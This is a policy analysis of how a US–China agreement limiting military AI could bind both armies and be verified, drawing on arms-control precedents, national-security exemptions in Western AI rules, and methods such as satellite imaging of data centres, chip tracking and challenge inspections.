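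On the public evidence, the event could have been a small nuclear test, an earthquake or a mine blast. Seismologists can sometimes narrow down the cause when the signal is stronger. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that a magnitude 4.8 event near the test site resembled earlier earthquakes more than past nuclear tests.

By September the United States and China were holding quiet talks on China's arsenal amid American doubts about China's compliance, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026) reports that on 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear blasts.

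The treaty would offer a better way to settle such disputes, through on-site inspections, but only after it takes effect. That requires ratification by both China and the United States, and neither has ratified it.

### Verification, interest or cost

American officials conclude that a promise needs checks and penalties. DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, told senators that he would seek only "verifiable and enforceable" agreements. Yeaw argues that keeping a strict ban while rivals test puts the United States at a disadvantage, according to The Washington Times (2026). Chinese officials say that China has always kept its word and that Washington makes accusations to excuse its own plans. China's envoy in Geneva claimed that the country had "always adhered" to the testing halt, Newsday reported.

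The American view fits part of the record. China's conduct looks best under the chemical convention, which has inspectors, and most doubtful under the biological one, which has none. But this comparison is partly circular, because inspectors produce evidence of good behaviour, and without them a country that complies has little evidence to offer. Accusations are also more common where monitoring is weak, because nobody can refute them. Monitoring would have refuted an allegation of a 50-kiloton Chinese test in 2020 within hours, since a test that large is easy to detect.

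China's interests explain the chemical case at least as well. A country with nuclear weapons and modern missiles has little use for mustard gas, and China wants Japan to clean up the chemical weapons it left there. But low military value alone does not explain restraint. Erath (2026) points out in *Time To Fund the OPCW* that chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993 despite a general view that they have little military use.

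The halt to nuclear testing is the most informative of the three, because China gave up tests its weapons designers would have liked to continue. It finished a series of tests before halting, when the United States had already stopped. But it has since roughly tripled its arsenal without any known full-size test, even though it has far less test data than the United States and would learn more from each new explosion.

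Fear of the consequences probably explains much of this restraint. The network would almost certainly detect a large test, and the United States and Russia would then feel free to resume their own. The American allegations concern tests below about 500 tons, where both the risk of detection and the likely consequences fall sharply. If they are true, the PLA keeps the part of the promise that others can see and breaks the rest; otherwise, China has observed more of the ban than anyone could have forced it to. In either case, China has observed the ban on tests large enough to detect for 30 years, under three leaders and through the reorganisation of the army.

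### What carries over to AI

A treaty on AI could cover the PLA as these three do, although the CMC would still have to order it to comply. The chemical convention also offers a model for the civilian side. Its inspectors visit commercial plants through an office in the industry ministry, and that ministry already monitors the country's computing power.

Disputes over definitions have complicated these treaties, as they did the missile pledges, and would complicate AI commitments too. Rodgers and Bermudez write that countries have never agreed on what counts as a nuclear test, but Liang writes that the negotiators shared an understanding that any self-sustaining chain reaction counts as one. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than 20 years to vote on whether police may spray a sedative.

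AI training produces no equivalent of the seismic signal from a nuclear test. An underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries, and nobody can prevent that entirely. The recordings also last, so analysts could re-examine those from June 2020 in 2026. The owner of a training run, by contrast, can delete its records. China has only one known nuclear test site but many data centres. A satellite may find a large data centre, but the building looks much the same whether the machines inside are training a model or running one. Techniques that might do for AI what seismology does for nuclear tests are still in development.

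The biological convention is therefore the closest match for military AI. In both fields a small team can do important work in an ordinary building, and the same experiment can serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose. If China declared two military computing clusters every year and left out a third, American officials might suspect the omission, but they would probably report, as they do about China's old biological programme, that they lacked the information to decide. The AI case would be harder in one respect, because the PLA wants better AI far more than it seems to want biological weapons.

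Recent talks with Washington suggest that Beijing might open some military sites. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cites an October 2026 CNN report that the two governments had discussed visits to each other's nuclear facilities and that China had raised the idea first. The Chinese news site Guancha adds that the talks were informal and also covered test sites. It also reports that China showed foreign diplomats around a nuclear plant in Chongqing in March, but that plant is retired. The PLA would reveal much more by admitting visitors to a working military data centre.

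## National-security exemptions in American and European AI rules

China's civilian AI rules mostly leave the army to regulate itself. The European Union, the Council of Europe and the United States have also written exceptions for defence or national security into their AI rules, and some of these are broader than China's. The Chinese exemption is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. China and the West differ more in what else restrains the exempted bodies and in who finds out when they break a rule.

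### The European exclusions

The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, covers AI systems ranging from chatbots to medical devices. Article 2(3), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, including private arms companies as well as defence ministries.

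Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers some military AI, such as a diagnostic system used by both an army and a hospital. The Act also places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and these are heavier for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A company that sells such a model to the public has to meet them even if an army is among its customers. A defence ministry that trained an equally large model for its own use would probably have no duties, which is nearly the same gap as in the hypothetical Chinese training licence.

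artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, an explanatory passage at the front of the law, justifies the military exclusion by citing the EU's founding treaty and the fact that defence policy is subject to public international law. The recital omits the word "exclusively", but recitals only help to interpret a law and cannot override its articles.

Negotiators settled the exclusion late in their talks, and it may not last in its present form. Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, points to tension with earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice and to how hard it is to separate national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, which it covers. The Act covers the police but makes concessions to them, such as letting them register high-risk systems in a part of the EU's database that the public cannot see.

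The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024, and the United States was among the first to sign. Under Article 3, countries "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities that protect their national security, though these activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this clause a "blanket exemption". Article 3 also leaves national defence outside the treaty because, as the European Commission (2025) explains, the Council's statute excludes it. The treaty therefore restrains armies less than the chemical and biological conventions do, although it also binds states.

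### American rules for national security systems

The White House budget office's guidance on AI, which American civilian agencies follow, does not cover "national security systems", roughly the computers that run military and intelligence work. In October 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum, NSM-25, and a framework of rules to cover them. The framework banned some uses, including removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons. Three weeks later Biden and Xi endorsed much the same principle in Lima.

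President Trump rescinded the Biden memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (2026) requires AI to be reliable and controllable and prohibits unlawful surveillance, but has no comparable list of forbidden uses. It gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for national security systems, which should match the civilian guidance "to the extent appropriate". It also provides for a classified annex. The administration's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), described the Biden document as outdated and burdensome. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum tells agencies little about how to protect people's rights.

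The change weakens the American claim to have firmer rules than China, because a president removed the framework with one signature, as Xi could remove a military regulation. It does not release the United States from its nuclear promise, and Congress had already put a similar policy into the defence act for 2025.

### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report serious safety incidents, and the larger ones must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law has no general military exemption, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and developers may redact published documents to protect national security. New York's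 law, which the state amended to follow California's closely, is due to take effect in January 2027.

Neither state could require the Pentagon to get a license for a training run, because the US Constitution keeps states from regulating federal operations. They can, however, regulate the commercial laboratories that supply the Pentagon. China's Cyberspace Administration is in a similar position with the PLA.

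### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon has a published rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before anyone uses it in operations. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

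The swarm of 50 drones from the earlier example could pass these reviews. The directive does not require manual control, so a commander could assess the area, decide to launch and let the drones choose their own targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who said the directive means that a human operator "has always been in the loop", which is stricter than the text. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, attributes part of the problem to disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means.

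Under the last three defence acts, the Pentagon must brief Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and notify the committees of any waiver within 30 days. The waiver notice must be unclassified and state the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, though it may have a classified annex. No published Chinese rule requires the Central Military Commission (CMC) to report comparable information to anyone.

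Trump's memorandum also ordered a new version of the directive by early September, but the Pentagon had apparently not published one by early December. A week after the order, Senator Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgement (Gallego 2026).

None of this limits the training of frontier models. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but it defines "major" as having at least 500 users a year and excludes systems still in research. Basumallik and colleagues observe that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. A secret model with 40 users could therefore escape assessment in the United States about as easily as one at a PLA university could in China. The act also created a committee to prepare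 the Pentagon for artificial general intelligence, with a report due on 31 January 2027, but at the end of June there was still no public sign that the committee existed. In his January AI strategy, Hegseth accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

### What Congress may add

The defence bill for 2027 would regulate military AI directly. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the draft that a Senate committee finished in June. The draft would write the directive's reviews into law, require a way for operators to intervene or take manual control, and require weapons to record how they selected targets. It would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though AI could still help choose nuclear targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses.

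The House draft is less detailed and defers more to the Pentagon. Congress was still negotiating the bill in early December, so the Senate's rules may not be in the final version. Even if they are, the office that would test the weapons may struggle, because the Pentagon has asked to cut its funding by two-thirds.

### Lawyers, auditors, courts and reporters

A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether any new weapon would be unlawful. China is a member and the United States is not, although the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy. China therefore has the stronger formal obligation, but neither military normally publishes its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether a review has ever stopped an AI weapon.

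Inspectors general, who audit American agencies from inside, have done some useful work. In 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general found that military units and contractors had not consistently protected the data in their AI projects. The office's independence has been less secure since Trump dismissed its head and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025.

European courts have sometimes gone further. In February 2023 Germany's constitutional court ruled against laws that let police in Hesse and Hamburg analyse their databases automatically. But judges are usually more reluctant to second-guess an army than the police.

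The press is often the quickest way for outsiders to learn about military AI. In 2018, reports that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage led thousands of its employees to protest. Google let the contract lapse, and the Pentagon continued the work with other companies. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported on an internal memo about a new American command for autonomous weapons. The article appeared on 2 December 2026, two months after Hegseth proposed the command. A Chinese journalist who published an equivalent document from the Central Military Commission would risk prison.

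### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 that barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on a court opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

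The Pentagon had a serious argument. Elected governments and the law normally decide what armed forces may do, and a general does not want a supplier to be able to veto an operation midway. Anthropic wanted an assurance that the Pentagon would not use its product for two purposes, one of which the Pentagon's own directive permits after review.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

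The contract terms failed to restrain the Pentagon, which dropped Anthropic as a supplier and kept its freedom of action. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would have removed only the designations, and the Pentagon could still have bought another company's model for the same purposes. Trump's June memorandum then made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or alter an AI system that the forces depend on, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The memorandum allows waivers of up to a year.

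Because the dispute was public, anyone in Beijing could learn which uses the company had refused to allow, when the two men met and what the judges thought. If the PLA demanded the same terms from DeepSeek, foreigners might hear nothing. DeepSeek would also have trouble challenging the demand in court, because China's Administrative Litigation Law excludes suits over acts of state in national defence.

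### How China compares

| | China | United States | EU countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from civilian AI rules? | Yes for the army, partly for the security services | Yes, for national security systems | Yes, for purely military and national-security uses |
| Separate published rule for the exempted bodies? | None known that limits military AI | Yes for autonomous weapons; the policy for other systems is under revision and partly secret | Varies by country; the AI Act supplies none |
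| Can outsiders learn of a breach? | Mainly through foreign intelligence, leaks or Party announcements | Sometimes, through Congress, lawsuits, auditors and the press | Sometimes, through parliaments, courts and the press |

The table supports the Chinese case on exemptions and the Western case on information.

A Chinese negotiator could argue with some force that the PLA should not have to accept limits that American and European militaries have not accepted. Article 54 of China's data law at least requires the army to base its data rules on the statute, while Article 2(3) of the European act places no obligations on armies. The United States withdrew its main list of forbidden national-security uses of AI after less than two years and blacklisted a company that insisted on two limits. Trump's memorandum also calls for "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries",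 which is close to the "absolute military advantage" that China's 2021 paper said countries should not pursue. PLA generals could fairly raise the same objection if Xi ordered them to give something up.

The Western reply is that exempt activity is easier to observe in the United States than in China. China can read the Pentagon's directive, follow debates in Congress and learn from leaks, all without sending inspectors. The United States gets far less information from China, so if both governments broke the same promise, the American breach would be more likely to come out. The agreement would therefore constrain the United States more.

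This reply is right about the direction of the difference but can exaggerate its size. The National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years before Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013, even though several judges and members of Congress knew. Congress, auditors and courts also enforce American law, so they would largely ignore a promise to China unless it became part of that law. A cautious Chinese planner would not rely on these institutions to enforce such a promise.

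### A clause for both armies

A reciprocal clause would have to override the exemptions by name. In China, it would cover the PLA, the People's Armed Police, both security ministries and the defence conglomerates. In the United States, it would cover the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons. It should also apply to any company working for these bodies, so that neither government could outsource a forbidden training run.

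Each government would then have to issue and publish a matching order to its own forces. China would need a Central Military Commission order signed by Xi. The United States would need a presidential directive or, preferably, a statute, which a later president could not cancel alone. Neither side could use a classified annex to loosen the limit.

Exceptions need the most careful wording. A good model is the American rule on waivers, which requires written notice within 30 days stating the reason, the system and the duration. Under the agreement, the notice would also go to the other government. Cancelling the order should require several months' warning, and a government that found a serious breach should be free to suspend its own matching limit. Given what happened to Anthropic, the clause should also bar either government from punishing a supplier for refusing work that the agreement bans.

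The United States would first have to resolve a conflict with its own policy. Trump's memorandum requires that no adversary be able to disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. A device that let China halt an American military training run might well violate this requirement, while one that only reported the run's size probably would not.

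## How outsiders could detect a breach

Even if a promise names both armies, each government still needs a way to tell whether the other has broken it. How hard a breach is to detect depends mostly on the evidence it leaves.

| Commitment | What a breach would leave to see | How well outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on large training runs | Thousands of chips, a large power supply, weeks of heat | Poorly today, well in about five years if both governments work at it |
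| Ban on a type of weapon | The weapon, in tests, parades, exports or wreckage | Fairly well, if it looks different from permitted weapons |
| Limit on cyber use | A damaged network and some code | The damage, yes; the culprit, sometimes; the preparations, hardly ever |
| Limit on surveillance | Cameras, tenders, the experience of the people watched | In part, mostly through leaks and purchases |
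| Human-control rule | Usually nothing | Hardly at all |

A cap on training is the easiest commitment to check because training a very large model requires a great many specialised chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling. A weapons ban is also fairly easy to check when the forbidden weapon has a distinctive shape. Satellite images could show how many large unmanned submarines are in a harbour, but not which ones may fire without permission.

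Harack and colleagues consider robust agreements on creating cyber weapons infeasible, because states can develop and store the weapons in secret. Victims of a cyberattack also often cannot discover who carried it out. A promise not to attack power grids is still easier to check than a promise not to prepare such an attack, because people would notice the outage.

The human-control rule is the hardest for outsiders to check. In the example of the 50-drone swarm, a version that waits for an officer to approve each target may differ from one that does not by a single software setting, which the army could change the day after an inspection. Film of the attack would show the same explosions in both cases. The best evidence would be a log of who approved each target, but the army would keep that log. Even an accurate log would not show whether the officer had examined each target or simply pressed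 the button 50 times.

### 140 megawatts seen from orbit

If the PLA built a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, it might draw about 140 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip including servers and networking. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building.

FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) describes what an analyst would look for in images of a data center. Cooling towers have rows of large round fans, backup generators look like lines of pale containers, and an electrical substation has transformers and steel frames. The analyst counts and measures the cooling units, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to estimate how much power the computers could use. Dividing that power by 1.4 kilowatts per chip gives an estimate of how many chips the site could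 run.

Each step adds some error. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, warns that such estimates can vary by up to a factor of two depending on fan speed, according to TechSpot. If the error could go either way, a true figure of 140 megawatts might be estimated at anywhere from 70 to 280 megawatts, or from 50,000 to 200,000 chips. FAS reports that Epoch's method put xAI's Colossus site in Tennessee at about 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300.

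The image would also not show what kind of chips were inside or what they were doing. Thermal cameras help a little, because they can show whether a site is running. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, on the news site Space.com, describes an image with a resolution of 3.5 metres that shows where heat escapes from a 700-megawatt site. That site uses about as much electricity as 300,000 homes. At the same rate, the imagined military cluster would use as much as 60,000 homes.

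None of this needs Chinese consent, and a satellite can photograph an army base as easily as a commercial park. The main difficulty is knowing where to look. FAS considers ordinary satellite images useful for tracking construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding data centres, because the buildings can look too generic to recognise. Its analysis focuses on sites of at least 50–100 megawatts. Fifty megawatts would power about 36,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, and a smaller cluster might fit into an existing building that nobody has a reason to study.

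### What Epoch learned about Horinger

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied these methods to a Chinese site. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, built the campus in Inner Mongolia. Its three zones contain nearly identical three-storey buildings, but in the North zone, one roof had only three cooling towers and some small chillers, and another had no visible cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. That left four densely cooled buildings in the other two zones, with enough cooling equipment for an estimated 286 megawatts of computing.

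They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated log of the site, also mentions parked cars. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation by August 2026.

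The rest of the estimate uses information that satellites can't supply. Epoch assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, a rate reported for the surrounding district, which puts the three working buildings at about 170 megawatts. It uses Huawei's sales to estimate which chips are in them, allowing four months between sale and installation. The result is about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. That works out to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, close to the figure in the example above.

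Epoch compares Chinese and American machines by converting all chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. It estimates that Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows that the central estimate was 89,000 before a revision on 6 November, a small change compared with the width of that range.

That range may be precise enough to enforce a cap on training. If Huawei could run the buildings as one machine, a cluster equal to 81,000 H100s, working at a third of its peak speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks. The run would take about 14 weeks under the low estimate and less than four under the high one. An inspectorate enforcing a cap of 10²⁶ operations would therefore want to watch Horinger whichever estimate was right.

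A secret military site would be harder to assess. Huawei's documents indicate that Horinger has servers designed for training large models, and a local government announced that one building there had completed its acceptance filing. The army would not publish such information. Analysts could still count a secret site's cooling towers and estimate its electrical capacity, but they would have to guess which chips it used and how many racks were full.

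Outsiders might also misidentify who is using a data centre. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another site in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, whose chips are "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok. If outsiders are unsure who uses one of China's largest commercial data centres, they would probably not notice the army renting part of one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* acknowledges the difficulty of identifying users, and adds that some cooling systems are hard to see from outside, although this is rare at modern AI sites.

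### Counting chips

Outsiders can verify only part of a state's compliance by satellite. Baker and colleagues divide the verification of a rule on large-scale computing into four tasks: establishing that a laboratory's reports of its work are true, that the reported work obeys the rule, that the known machines did nothing else, and that no unknown machines exist. A state that wanted to cheat would do so where it was least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 90% of false reports but only 30% of hidden clusters, the scheme as a whole would have about a 30% chance of detecting a breach.

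Secret data centres are a particular worry with an army. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on searches for hidden sites. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the production line and track them from there. Chips already in use are harder to track. Governments would have to declare them, and inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that they stayed there.

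Outsiders could also estimate a chip's location by sending it a signal from a server at a known place and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Several servers together can narrow the area down. An army might accept this more readily than a visit by inspectors because it would show only roughly where a chip is. But the method would need new chips or an added processor, and each chip would have to hold a secret digital key that nobody could extract, because anyone with the key could answer from somewhere else.

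Without Chinese cooperation, outsiders can only estimate China's total computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates. One added up chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling and rented foreign machines and reached about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other worked from demand and reached 2.8 million, but its author admits to a good deal of guessing, so the close agreement may be luck.

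Smuggling alone makes China's total stock of AI chips hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The gap between those figures equals 16 sites the size of Horinger. A military cluster of 100,000 Ascend 910C chips would have the computing power of about 76,000 H100s, less than 3% of China's estimated total, so outsiders could not notice its absence from a national count this rough.

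### Checking reported work by sampling

Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what the chips were used for. Under the schemes that Harack and Baker and their respective colleagues describe, a laboratory would record the code, data and intermediate results of every large job. It would keep these records and give inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. If the laboratory later produced a different file, the string would not match.

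The inspectors would then pick segments of the job at random. The laboratory would release those segments inside a neutral, jointly guarded data centre, where machines would repeat the calculations and report only whether the results matched the record. If a laboratory had invented 5% of a training record and inspectors repeated 60 randomly chosen segments, the chance of missing every false one would be just under 5% (0.95⁶⁰). They would not need to repeat the whole run, but they would need further tests to catch fabricated records that reproduce correctly.

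Inspectors would also have to account for chip time not covered by the reported jobs. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the reported jobs account for 70 million, the missing two million are enough for about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations on Ascend 910C chips running at a third of their peak. That gap would hardly matter under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, because it is less than 2% of a forbidden run, but it could hide a complete violation of a 10²⁴ cap. A stricter cap would restrain the army more but would be much harder for inspectors to check.

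To measure the chip-hours, Baker and colleagues consider security features inside the AI chips, devices that sample the traffic between chips, and sensors that record power use. They think the features in current chips are probably too weak to withstand a determined government, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Separate devices could be added to existing data centres. Harack and colleagues think these might take as little as several months of focused work, though Baker and colleagues' doubts about evasion apply to them too. According to tomsmilton, more than 1,000 AI company employees signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools.

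All of this depends on Chinese consent, and the PLA would have good reason to refuse to send its training data to a building that Americans help to guard. Scher and Thiergart discuss a method that may suit an army better. Training a large model requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a finished model can answer questions over a slow connection to the outside. Inspectors could therefore allow fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips but only very slow links between groups. They could check the cables without seeing any code. One group of 128 H100s would need more than 70 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but it could still run a secret intelligence model every day.

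### Inspectors, interviews and informers

Physical inspection is the one strong method that governments could start using now. To cover military sites, the agreement would need to allow challenge inspections, which are visits made at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes this right, but no country has ever used it. The convention also lets the host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before inspectors enter. An AI treaty could not simply copy that rule, because the computers are what the inspectors would want to see.

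Challenge inspections suit limits on hardware better than limits on software, because a programmer can delete a file in seconds but nobody can easily empty a hall of 100,000 chips in a few days. On a base, inspectors could count chips, read power meters and check seals while Chinese officers escorted them throughout, as hosts do during nuclear inspections. Harack and colleagues also advise states to keep AI machines away from other secret equipment, so that inspectors visiting a data centre do not also see, for example, a missile unit. For armies that will not reveal where their machines are, they suggest research on data centres in containers, which inspectors could check before the army moved them to a secret location.

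The PLA could still refuse access to a site. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could define refusal as a breach, and that other governments may presume a state that refuses is hiding something. That presumption would sometimes be unfair, since an army can have lawful secrets at the same site. They therefore suggest responding in steps, starting with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation, a temporary halt at the site and partial penalties.

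Outsiders might also learn of a breach from someone involved, since a large training project employs engineers, electricians, accountants and guards. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for many kinds of rule. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the result depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal they are. A Chinese officer who told foreigners about a secret cluster would risk a charge of espionage. A hotline run by the Central Military Commission (CMC) would be safer to call, and the army has previously asked the public for tips about corruption in purchasing. But the hotline would help foreign governments only if the CMC shared the reports with them.

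| Method | Works without Chinese consent? | Works inside a military base? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Yes | Shows buildings, power and cooling, but not what the chips do |
| Chip totals from trade and sales | Yes, roughly | No, since they do not show where chips went |
| Position reports from chips | No | Yes, if the army accepts suitable chips |
| Sampling of reported work | No | Only if the army trusts the neutral data centre |
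| Limits on links between chips | No | Yes, with access to the cables |
| Challenge inspection | No | Yes, if the CMC opens the site |
| Interviews | No | Only with the CMC's permission |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Sometimes, at great personal risk |
| Spying and intercepts | Yes | Sometimes |

### How the proposals treat secret programmes

The main proposals all focus on chips and assume a state determined to cheat, but they differ in how much an army would have to reveal.

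| Proposal | Finding a secret state programme | Protecting military secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Follow chips from the factory; inspect data centres | Tests that reveal only whether a rule holds; limits on links between chips |
| Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | Compare declarations with satellite images and intelligence | Neutral data centre; separate sites for AI; possibly movable containers |
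| Baker and colleagues, July 2025 | Six layers of checks, from chip features to spying | The same kind of secure testing; no checks on small-scale computing |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Intelligence, power monitoring, challenge inspections and whistleblowers | Accepts some risk of leaks; hopes that chip features will reduce inspections |

Baker and colleagues designed their six layers so that each could in principle verify compliance alone. Three are technical (chip features, traffic-monitoring devices and power sensors), and the others are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The layers are valuable for a military agreement because they overlap. A PLA laboratory that got around the power sensors could still be exposed by its own staff.

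Harack and colleagues regard inspectors and interviews as quick to arrange and politically useful, but too unreliable and too great a security risk to verify an agreement by themselves. They would base verification mainly on hardware that both sides had examined. If they are right, the United States and China have to do much of the engineering before they can sign a strict agreement. Scher and Thiergart are more willing to start with existing methods. They argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so a government in a hurry could accept intrusive visits now and replace them with devices later.

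The strictest proposal, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The PLA laboratory that asked for 16 H100 chips in May 2025 would have been exactly at the limit, so it could have kept them without international supervision.

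That rule would close most of the gap between civilian regulators and the army because it would apply no matter who owns the chips, but it would also be the hardest to enforce. Sixteen chips draw about 22 kilowatts, no more than ten or so homes, which is too little for a satellite to detect. To find small clusters, the treaty would rely on chip records, informers and spies. It would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, and thermal imaging can't detect research ideas. The PLA could more easily accept a cap of 10²⁶ with inspections of a few dozen large sites than a treaty that covers every military laboratory, but the looser cap would leave the army free to train models well above the scale of DeepSeek's V3.

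### Procurement notices and the risk of losing them

Much of the public evidence about the PLA's AI comes from its own procurement notices. For detecting a breach, their great advantage over satellite images is that they include the purpose of a purchase. A notice might show that a cyber unit wants a model for attack training, while an image might show only a new building with cooling towers. Under a training cap, a military university's request to buy 20,000 AI chips would be a clear warning. Notices can also offer weak evidence of compliance with the human-control rule if drone contracts include an approval step.

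If the army published no procurement notice for a large computing cluster in a given year, outsiders could conclude very little from that, because the army does not advertise its most secret purchases.

Outsiders could also lose access to the PLA's procurement notices. The PLA publishes them to attract suppliers, so hiding them completely would work against that purpose, but it could limit access to registered Chinese companies. The requests that Probasco and colleagues collected are already offline. In 2023 CNKI, a large Chinese academic database, cut foreign universities off from part of its collection. Citing each document in a study lets readers check the study's claims, but it also shows Chinese officials which documents to remove.

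An agreement could protect these sources. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites or obstruct them through deliberate concealment. A modern version could require both governments to leave the cooling equipment of large data centres in view and to keep publishing unclassified military contracts. China might well agree to leave the equipment in view, since the buildings are visible anyway, but it would probably see publishing the contracts as helping American intelligence.

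### Whether partial detection is worth having

A government considering cheating has to take even a moderate chance of discovery into account. R Street's objection that cheating would go unnoticed assumes that checks have to be nearly perfect. The chance of discovery also grows with time. If outsiders had a 20% chance each year of finding a secret cluster, they would have a 67% chance of finding it within five years. Large projects take years. At Horinger, 20 months passed between the first clearing of land and the opening of the first AI building, and training had yet to begin.

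The penalty for a breach matters as much as the chance of discovery. If China would lose three times as much from discovery as it gained from the breach, cheating would leave it worse off on average once the chance of discovery passed one in three. The other side could inflict much of that loss by dropping its own limits.

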